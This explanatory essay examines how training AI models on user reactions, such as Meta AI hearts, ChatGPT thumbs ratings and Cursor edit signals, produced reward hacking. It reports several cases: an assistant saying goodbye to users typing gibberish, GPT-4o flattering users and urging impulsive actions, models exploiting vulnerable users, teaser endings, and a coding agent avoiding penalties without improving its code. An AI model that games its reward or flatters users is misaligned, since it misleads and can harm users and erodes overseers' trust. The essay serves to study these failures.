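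Each rating in the study applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies. People who choose to leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The results support the claim that some real users reward harmful conversations, but they don't show that Claude learned its behaviour from such ratings.

Such conversations are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Vulnerable users aren't necessarily gameable, and both figures are below the 2% that Williams and colleagues tested. But at 100 million conversations a day, these rates would produce about 76,000 and 300,000 such conversations daily. If the number of examples matters more than their share, that could be enough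 for a model to learn from, even if only a small fraction of users leave a rating.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, and had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Picking from more replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably have favoured such replies, so a reward model with broader aims seems safer, but this one did not reliably discourage them.

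### Larger models and a different training method

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated parts of the simulation with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions, making half the users in each gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users, then calculated the rank correlation (which runs from −1 to 1) between this difference and model size.

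Larger models were less harmful in therapy-talk (correlation −0.84) but more harmful in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72). In therapy-talk, replies could earn high ratings safely, for example through a better tone, and larger models did this more often. The other two settings had no character notes, so a model had to infer from the wording of a message whether the user wanted validation or held entrenched views. Further experiments linked the difference between settings partly to these implicit clues and partly to whether the chatbot was playing a therapist.

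It is hard to predict what much stronger assistants would do, because all 11 models are small and old by current standards, and greater ability apparently helps a model both to please users safely and to recognise those it can exploit. Most safety tests run before training did not predict which models would become harmful. The exception was a sycophancy test. In the action-advice setting, models that were less sycophantic on this test turned out less harmful.

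The training method also affects whether a model learns harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues selected the best and worst conversations from a large batch, so even a very rare tactic could become a training example. Eshuijs and colleagues compared only five replies to the same prompt, which gives a model that seldom produces harmful advice few chances to be rewarded for it. They found that this protection fails when the training replies come from outside the model's own output. A company could therefore lose the protection by training a new assistant on logs of an older one's conversations.

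## Meta AI and the heart reaction

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to attach a heart to it. In 2025, Meta used logged hearts as training labels for versions of the assistant and tested these versions on real users, as Han and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Meta's work on follow-up corrections used the text of users' messages instead. The models trained on hearts received more of them, but also said goodbye more often, sometimes to people who had only said hello.

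### Why Meta chose hearts

Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, but Meta AI has enough traffic to collect many hearts. Hearts are also easy to interpret and are linked to whether people keep using the assistant. Han and colleagues checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts sent on the first day, they found that a rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

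This is weaker support than it looks. People who like the assistant probably give more hearts and also come back more, so getting more hearts might not make anyone stay. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference for such a rare reaction. The model that raised the heart rate most in the live test raised it by 0.028 points. If hearts caused people to stay, and the relationship held at that scale, the odds of staying would rise by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no retention figures from the test.

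### The heart reward model

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They chose the replies so that a tenth had hearts, about a hundred times the natural share, to give the model enough examples to learn from.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score for replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and many of the replies it scored highest were warm farewells. It also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering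 the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the lower scores.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three reward models. The helpfulness model had learned from annotators' comparisons, and the safety model from annotators' judgements of harmful replies. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four replies and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Leaving out that penalty, the objective was roughly

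$$0.7\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim H}[h(x,y)] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}[s(x,y)] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim L}[\ell(x,y)]$$

where $h$, $s$ and $\ell$ are the helpfulness, safety and heart scores. The weight $w$ was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" version and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one.

The three expectations are taken over different sets of prompts, $H$, $S$ and $L$. On the prompts in $L$, which came from real traffic, which of the four replies won depended only on the heart score, so a cheerful goodbye could win no matter how unhelpful it was. The other two rewards could counteract this only indirectly, through what the model learned on other prompts.

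### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
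| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 (a 9.7% increase) and 1,280 (a 28% increase). The 95% confidence intervals are 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller increase and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as an independent trial, although one enthusiastic user may give several hearts. If this doubled the variance, the 9.7% increase would no longer be statistically significant, but the 28% increase would still be, by a wide margin.

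The helpfulness score fell by about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Differences between scores are meaningful, because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula. A drop of 0.25 points implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

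Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions also ended replies with about half as many questions, such as whether the user needed further help. In one comparison, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline ends by asking what is on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply assures them that tough times pass and ends with a list of resources.

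The aggressive version produced the strangest conversations. In one that Han and colleagues reproduce, a user types gibberish several times in a row, and each time the assistant says goodbye and offers to be there if the user needs anything. In another, the assistant wishes the user a fantastic Saturday, the user says "ok", and the assistant says goodbye again. The assistant said goodbye like this most often when the user's message was unclear or contained no real request.

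Han and colleagues classify the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat itself in this way. That seems generous, since the model said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. In one of their sample comparisons, it answered a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

### How a goodbye came to score well

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, as they do with the thumbs-up for Meta's AI characters. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Both the goodbye and the heart probably happened because a satisfied user was leaving, but the reward model learned to score goodbyes highly. Training then made the assistant say goodbye more often, including in conversations that users didn't want to end.

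The reward model had the earlier conversation as input, so it could in principle have learned that a goodbye is a good sign only when the user is leaving. But the older assistants in the logs presumably rarely answered a greeting with a farewell, so the logs would contain little evidence of how users react when this happens. The reward model therefore had to extrapolate, and did so badly. Nie and colleagues found that their user-signal models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

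Han and colleagues had anticipated part of this difficulty. Each heart belongs to a different conversation, so it is hard to tell whether the reply or something earlier prompted it. To test how much this matters, they took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one randomly chosen reply from each pair, and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs.

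The test was too easy, though, because it left out the correlation that later caused the goodbyes. In real traffic, a user who has just written a warm thank-you is far more likely to give a heart, whatever the assistant says next. In the test, the researchers picked the reply at random, so the conversation before it could not help predict whether the label would be good or bad.

### More hearts per message from shorter conversations

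Meta measured hearts per prompt, and an assistant can raise that figure by ending conversations early, without pleasing anyone more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has 1,000 conversations of ten replies each, and that one user in a hundred gives a heart, always to the last reply. That makes 10 hearts for 10,000 replies, or 0.1%. A new version stops asking closing questions and wraps up two replies sooner. The same ten users give ten hearts, but over 8,000 replies, so the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. Even if one of those users found the ending abrupt and gave no heart, the rate would be up by 12.5%.

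Li splits the result of an A/B test into a performance effect, which is the change in results on the same mix of messages, and a composition effect, which comes from a change in the mix. In the example, the heart rate stays at 1% for last replies and zero for all others, so the performance effect is zero. The whole gain is a composition effect of 0.025 × 1%, or 0.025 percentage points, because last replies rise from 10% to 12.5% of the total.

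It is unknown whether this happened at Meta. Halving the number of closing questions could well have shortened conversations, but Han and colleagues don't report how long conversations lasted or how many hearts each user gave. Meta must have had both figures, and either would help show whether it did.

### Fooling the reward model or changing users

The numbers from the experiment suggest that the goodbyes arose because the assistant exploited a faulty correlation in a fixed reward model, with little effect on anyone's behaviour. Most of the extra hearts, however, seem to have come from the assistant changing what real users did.

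No users took part in the training. The hearts came from old conversations, so trial and error could teach the assistant only that goodbyes raised the reward model's score, not that real people respond to them. The live test suggests that the goodbyes had little effect on the number of hearts. Per million replies, the aggressive version produced about 20,800 more containing "bye" than the baseline, but only 280 more hearts. In the logs, a goodbye doubled the chance of a heart. If the same had been true of every extra goodbye, together they would have brought in about 21 hearts, or 7% of the increase. Goodbyes to people typing gibberish presumably brought in fewer.

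But users did give more hearts. The increases were 9.7% and 28%, compared with the roughly 18% and 33% expected from the predicted scores in the table, and both predictions fall within the margins of error. If the training had only exploited errors in the reward model, real hearts would not have increased along with the predicted ones.

The cheerful tone is the most likely cause, since the gains were largest in role-play and companionship. Shorter conversations may account for part of the rise, and counting the word "bye" misses other goodbyes, such as "take care". The helpfulness score fell as hearts rose, so the hearts are poor evidence that the answers got better, though a cheerful tone may be good in itself.

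The two readings have different consequences if a company retrains in a closed loop, because new data would tend to correct the reward model's mistakes but reinforce the influence on users. The aggressive version's conversations would include thousands of goodbyes that received no heart, so a new reward model trained on them could learn to score goodbyes lower. It would still reward whatever led users to send hearts, whether or not the answers were good.

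### Lowering the weight

Han and colleagues suggest trying several weights and choosing one that raises hearts without much damage. They prefer the moderate version, which had about 35% of the aggressive version's gain in hearts and 28% of its loss in helpfulness. That seems a fair trade, but the moderate version also had 62% of the increase in "bye" and roughly the same drop in closing questions. Reducing the weight by two thirds clearly reduced these last two side effects by less than two thirds, though two versions are too few to establish a trend and the moderate version's gain in hearts is imprecise.

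This makes sense if a smaller weight only weakens the incentive to add goodbyes. On the heart prompts, nothing discouraged them. Some rewards are also much easier to earn than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, coding and software tool use, and found that a model often concentrates on the easiest reward regardless of the weights. Adding a friendly farewell is surely easier than giving a better answer.

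Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally correlated, but this didn't help, because such a correlation describes the replies an assistant already gives. Training reinforces any change that raises the heart score, and some of the easiest ways to raise it had nothing to do with helpfulness.

Another way to limit the pressure is to stop training earlier. Nie and colleagues began doing this after a failure with the twelfth version of their character model. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, so the disagreement could have served as a warning. The team now aims to keep such win rates below 65%. It also tried using predicted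 hearts, but kept only predictions of thumbs-up and of whether the user would continue.

A company can also balance a user signal against other user signals. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) does this for Ash, a mental health chatbot. The researchers' model predicts 39 user behaviours, including agreement, insight, complaints and returning days later. In simulations, choosing replies only for the user's agreement raised predicted retention 95% as much as a weighted mix of 26 signals did. But it also led the simulated users to write shorter messages, which the researchers interpret as opening up less. The mix avoided this trade-off better than any single signal, and a model trained on it improved retention in a live test.

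Even the mix caused problems when Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximise it directly. Replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. For the model they tested on real users, they instead trained on preferences among the chatbot's own candidate replies, which kept the chatbot closer to its existing behaviour.

### Counting hearts only when a reply is helpful

Han and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, which they did not test. The heart reward would count only if the helpfulness score was high. With a threshold $t$, the reward for a reply could be

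$$R(x,y) = h(x,y) + w\,\ell(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x,y) \ge t]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the reply reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. They expect the helpfulness model to accept a goodbye when the user is leaving, but not one at every turn. The rule would also require Meta to score the same reply for both helpfulness and hearts, instead of using separate prompts. That change alone might prevent many of the goodbyes.

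Conditional rewards have shown encouraging results in other kinds of training where a computer can check the answer. Liu and colleagues found that making an easy reward conditional on a harder one worked better than giving the harder one more weight. *H²R* (2026) describes a similar rule for mathematics, in which a model gets credit for its intermediate steps only if the final answer is correct. Accuracy was 45.65% with this rule, 41.30% with a softer version and 39.13% without any condition.

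Helpfulness is harder to check than an arithmetic answer, and the score used to measure it varies continuously. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested thresholds on a reward model's scores in training meant to keep replies short. The thresholds made training unstable, and replies became too short. Multiplying the score by the reward for brevity worked better, because brevity then counts for more gradually as the score rises.

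A single threshold would also treat conversations unequally. Nie and colleagues found that their preference models gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations, so selecting low-scoring prompts picked four times too many role-play and romantic ones. If Meta's helpfulness model has the same bias, a single threshold would switch off the heart reward in many of those conversations and leave it on elsewhere. Comparing each reply with other replies to the same message would avoid this.

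The condition is a promising way to prevent senseless goodbyes, because a competent judge of helpfulness would not rate them highly. It would do less to prevent influence on users, because training would still favor the qualifying replies that got more hearts, just as training in the therapy simulation still favored the replies that passed the filter and got higher ratings. A helpful answer that ends the conversation early could also still raise the number of hearts per message.

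## ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, A/B tests and teaser endings

Meta tested the models it had trained on users' heart reactions with a sample of users. In April 2025, OpenAI made a model trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the default in ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

### The April 2025 update

The model was a new version of GPT-4o. A week after its release, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of what went wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many small changes that staff had usually tested separately. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of these changes added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

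OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

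In what it calls an "early assessment", OpenAI writes that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs reward probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Stored memories also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

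Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite explanation. They report that the teams that examined the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is compatible with the earlier explanation, but only theirs makes user approval the main cause. OpenAI has not published the weight it gave the thumbs reward, or results from a model trained without that reward. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, which makes other differences between them much easier to attribute to that reward. The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that a model trained partly on thumbs ratings can become sycophantic while its user metrics look healthy, but it gives little indication of how much the ratings contributed.

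The separate tests could easily have missed a combined effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below a plain one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.2 points towards flattery. Each change tested alone would leave the plain reply 0.3 points ahead, but all three together would put the flattering reply 0.1 points ahead, and reinforcement learning would start to make it more common.

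### Why the test results outweighed the doubts

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experienced staff talk to the model, and ran safety tests. It also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users seeking dangerous help. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

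Some staff who tried the model told colleagues that it felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good automated results and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the model. It launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

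The A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the model had already been trained to earn. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would also win more approval in the test. The test also measured which of two replies users chose and how they used the product, and flattery could plausibly improve both results. A good result therefore showed that the model pleased users, but not whether its answers had improved.

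The reason the model pleased test users and then drew so much ridicule is less obvious. Kelsey Piper, a writer at Vox, guessed at the time that this was a "New Coke phenomenon", as Fortune reported. In 1985, Coca-Cola introduced a sweeter recipe that had won taste tests, then brought back the old one after customers protested. Compliments may likewise be pleasant once but tiresome every day. The average rating may also have hidden disagreement, since it can rise when most users like a new version slightly more, even if a small minority detest it and complain on social media. A longer test would help detect whether users tire of the compliments, and looking at the spread of reactions would help detect an unhappy minority.

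OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is staff impressions or rough measurements and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to have volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback.

This safeguard would probably have stopped the April update, because staff had noticed the problem. But it applies only to the finished model. If the thumbs reward still favours agreeable replies, reviewers have to recognise the resulting sycophancy each time, even when it is much less obvious than praise for a soggy cereal cafe.

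### Choosing which version to launch

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the April update, narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

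Users' reactions therefore influenced the model twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to choose HH over the other candidates. The second influence is a form of outer selection, like the population-based training in the 2020 experiments, and would exist even if training used no user signal.

A launch decision resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. The company keeps a change, along with any side effects, if it raises the measured rate at which users return, and discards it otherwise. The rate may have risen because the answers were better, because the model contradicted people less, or because it hid gaps in its knowledge from users who would otherwise have tried a competitor.

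This is very weak optimisation, too weak to teach a model an elaborate strategy for handling different kinds of people. A yes-or-no decision supplies at most one bit of information per proposed update. Choosing the best of five candidates supplies $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, so five such choices in a year would supply fewer than 12 bits. By comparison, the simulated training on gameable users usually scored 160 conversations per setting in every round.

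Weak selection can still move a single broad trait, such as warmth. If return rates among five candidates follow a bell curve, the best of them is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery has a correlation of $\rho$ with the return rate, the expected increase in flattery from choosing that candidate is

$$\Delta = 1.16\,\rho$$

in standard deviations of flattery among the candidates. With a correlation of 0.3, each round adds about 0.35, and five rounds add about 1.7, provided that every new set of candidates varies as much as the last. Real tests are noisier than this, and staff sometimes intervene. Launch decisions probably did much less to shape assistants up to 2025 than training itself. They could matter more as tests become more frequent, and OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software, in September 2025.

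HH may have brought people back for reasons other than flattery, since engineers had also been working on its science, coding and intuition, and on the chatbot's memory, any of which might have made it more useful. But the aftermath illustrates how selection can accumulate, because withdrawing an update reverses only the latest round. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

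Experiments on users also help set less noticeable features of a model. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the default thinking time of its GPT-5.2 Thinking model after observing that users preferred faster responses, and in February it made another small reduction based on testing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe such experiments as a search for the best balance between speed and quality. Users notice a delay immediately but may never notice an error that more thinking would have prevented, so a test that relied only on their reactions would favour speed.

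### Return visits instead of time spent

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it puts less emphasis on time spent or clicks than on whether people leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that returning shows they found ChatGPT useful. OpenAI added that it had changed how it used feedback after the GPT-4o update and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details of either.

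Measuring return visits has an advantage over measuring time spent, because an assistant can solve a problem in one message without lowering its score. The two measures also favored different versions of the Chai app, where the version that produced the longest conversations did not keep the most users.

But people may also return because an assistant flatters them or because they have come to depend on it, and HH did well on this measure. Useful help can make people return less often, because someone who learns to write spreadsheet formulas from an assistant will ask it for fewer formulas.

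Heavy use doesn't reliably show that an assistant is good for people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Distressed or lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm. Either way, a rise in return visits could come partly from people who are doing badly.

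Such people may also be too few to noticeably affect an average. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, who are probably among its most regular visitors. If all of them became more dependent, the overall return rate would hardly rise, and any rise would look like an improvement.

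OpenAI has sometimes made decisions that went against its user metrics. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at resisting delusional ideas, although some users found it cold. By October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was telling staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and that competition had never been greater. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal can influence which candidate model managers launch, even though it is not a training label.

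### Endings that invite another message

In early March 2026, users began to complain that ChatGPT was ending its answers like clickbait. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* gives examples from a Reddit discussion. In one, ChatGPT explained the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut, then added, "There's one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts", and warned that the mistake could ruin the haircut. The user would have to reply to find out what it was.

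A teaser ending withholds something that could have been in the answer, so a user who follows up sends two messages to get what one might have provided. An ordinary offer, such as turning a recipe into a shopping list, instead proposes extra work that the user may not want. A company that counted messages would record more engagement in both cases.

OpenAI responded within days. In its release notes for March 16, it announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, launched on March 3, that "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses". The notes' examples of such phrasing include "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". A TechRadar journalist could already see a difference the next day, as *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reports.

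On May 5, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model and wrote that it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* links this change to casual requests for advice. Two notes on later updates to the same model, dated May 28 and June 24, cover topics such as pacing, formatting and how the model adapts when users push back. In an August 6 note on a newer model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI promises more focused answers. None of these three notes mentions how answers end.

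In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a different kind of prompt to continue. After a reply from Codex, its coding tool, a suggested next message may appear in the user's message box. The user can press Tab to accept it, then edit it before sending. This may save programmers some typing, but it would complicate any attempt to use follow-up messages as labels, because the system would have written some of the apparent user reactions.

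### Possible causes of the teasers

No public evidence links these endings to training on user signals. TechRadar describes them as designed to keep people in the conversation for as long as possible, but offers no evidence about how they arose. Suspecting a link is understandable, because training on whether users write again would reward a good teaser, and a year earlier OpenAI's staff had found HH too eager to keep conversations going.

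OpenAI wrote in its launch note for GPT-5.3 Instant that the model reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and that it reduced "unnecessary dead ends". This could mean that the model was trained to keep people talking, but the feedback may just have been complaints that staff had read, and the dead ends may have been needless refusals.

The most direct evidence points to the system prompt as the source of the teasers. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post from March 2026, describes tests on models without a system prompt. The author asked GPT-5 models how to rake a yard, a question that often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website, and got none in 450 attempts. If the true rate were 0.7%, the chance of seeing no teasers in 450 replies would be less than 5%. Another 864 replies to varied requests, from eight models made by OpenAI, Google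 and Anthropic, also contained none.

On the website, the teasers seemed to appear in several models at once, and the author could no longer produce them on March 17. New instructions could cause such a sudden change more easily than retraining each model. OpenAI had done this before, for instance in January 2026, when it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. However, the author used social media posts to infer when the teasers began, and calls that part speculative.

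The author acknowledges that even if the system prompt triggered the teasers, training may have made the models prone to respond to it that way. A company can also choose a system prompt by A/B test, so users' reactions could have favoured the teasers even if no model was trained on those reactions. No public evidence shows that this happened.

Ordinary offers of further help need a separate explanation, because the models made them without any system prompt:

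| Model | Replies with an unrequested offer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.6% |

The figures for Claude Sonnet and Opus come from only 42 and 33 replies, but the gap between the two small GPT-5.4 models and the rest is far too large to be chance. The two models had no instructions that could explain the habit, so it must come from how OpenAI trained them. That training need not have involved users. Annotators or AI judges may rate offers as helpful, or developers may have included offers in the sample answers the models learned to imitate.

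The habit could also be deliberate. In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum that predates GPT-5.3, a daily user complained that such endings felt artificial. The user guessed they were meant to encourage engagement and to help less experienced people who might not know how to respond. Both motives are plausible, and a product team could have both.

A reward can also create a verbal habit by accident. In April 2026, OpenAI explained in *Where the goblins came from* why its models had begun to mention goblins and other creatures. A reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured metaphors about them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per reply about 78 times as high as in all other replies. Training then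 spread the habit to other styles. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Its explanation did not involve users' reactions, and a reward with a similar flaw could have favoured offers or teasers.

Training on heart reactions made Meta's assistant say goodbye more often and ask fewer closing questions, which is the opposite of a teaser. How an assistant ends its replies depends on which user signals the company trains on and how it counts them, so knowing only that a company trains on such signals is not enough to predict those endings.

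### What the Model Spec promises

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In the February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI told the assistant not to "just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)". Two months later, with that rule still in force, OpenAI released an update that made the model do nearly that. No release test measured whether the model followed the rule.

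The Spec now also addresses engagement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a section headed "No other objectives" commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment has become more important since OpenAI began testing advertisements on its free and cheapest paid plans in February 2026, because longer conversations can give it more chances to show them. OpenAI says it generates answers independently of advertising.

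Avoiding sycophancy is one of the Spec's defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. Users can shift the assistant's tone implicitly, but changing its standards of truthfulness and objectivity takes an explicit instruction. OpenAI writes that these standards should not drift quietly. Training on thumbs ratings can cause such drift, because a user who rewards agreement has not asked the assistant to be less objective.

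OpenAI's promise about engagement concerns what it intends to optimise, but a team that picks the version with the most return visits may favour engagement without intending to. Thumbs ratings and return visits don't measure whether a conversation benefited the user. OpenAI accepts that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. In March 2026, it released a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. Such tests are more likely to catch a model that flatters everyone, as GPT-4o did, than one that has learned to flatter only the few users who reward it.

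## Cursor's coding agent and the penalties it learned to avoid

Programmers can run the code an assistant gives them, so their reactions should be better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, trains Composer on these reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company does this and two ways Composer had learned to avoid penalties without writing better code.

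### A new version every five hours

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. Cursor added training on live use because the person directing the agent is harder to simulate than the computer. Cursor's editor records how people react to the current version of the model. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the new version on several benchmarks, including its own, CursorBench. If the new version isn't significantly worse than the old one, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained.

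Live data are noisy because the model gets only one attempt at each request, according to *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the research lead on Composer 2 and an engineer from its infrastructure supplier. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, which helps to distinguish a hard task from a poor attempt. Live training therefore needs a lot of data for each update. People also won't use a weak agent long enough to give feedback, so live training can only refine an agent that is already good.

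In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Cursor had already used similar measures in November 2025 to judge a new search feature.

### When it pays to suggest nothing

Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward, but an earlier post about a simpler feature gives numbers that make the incentive easy to see. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected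 reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Suggesting therefore has a positive average reward only when $p$ is above 25%. At 15%, the average reward is −0.10, so any action with a reward of 0 is better. More generally, if acceptance earns a reward of $a$ and rejection a penalty of $b$, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. Cursor's actual reward for Tab is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

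For Tab, the reward is meant to produce this restraint, because bad suggestions distract people. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

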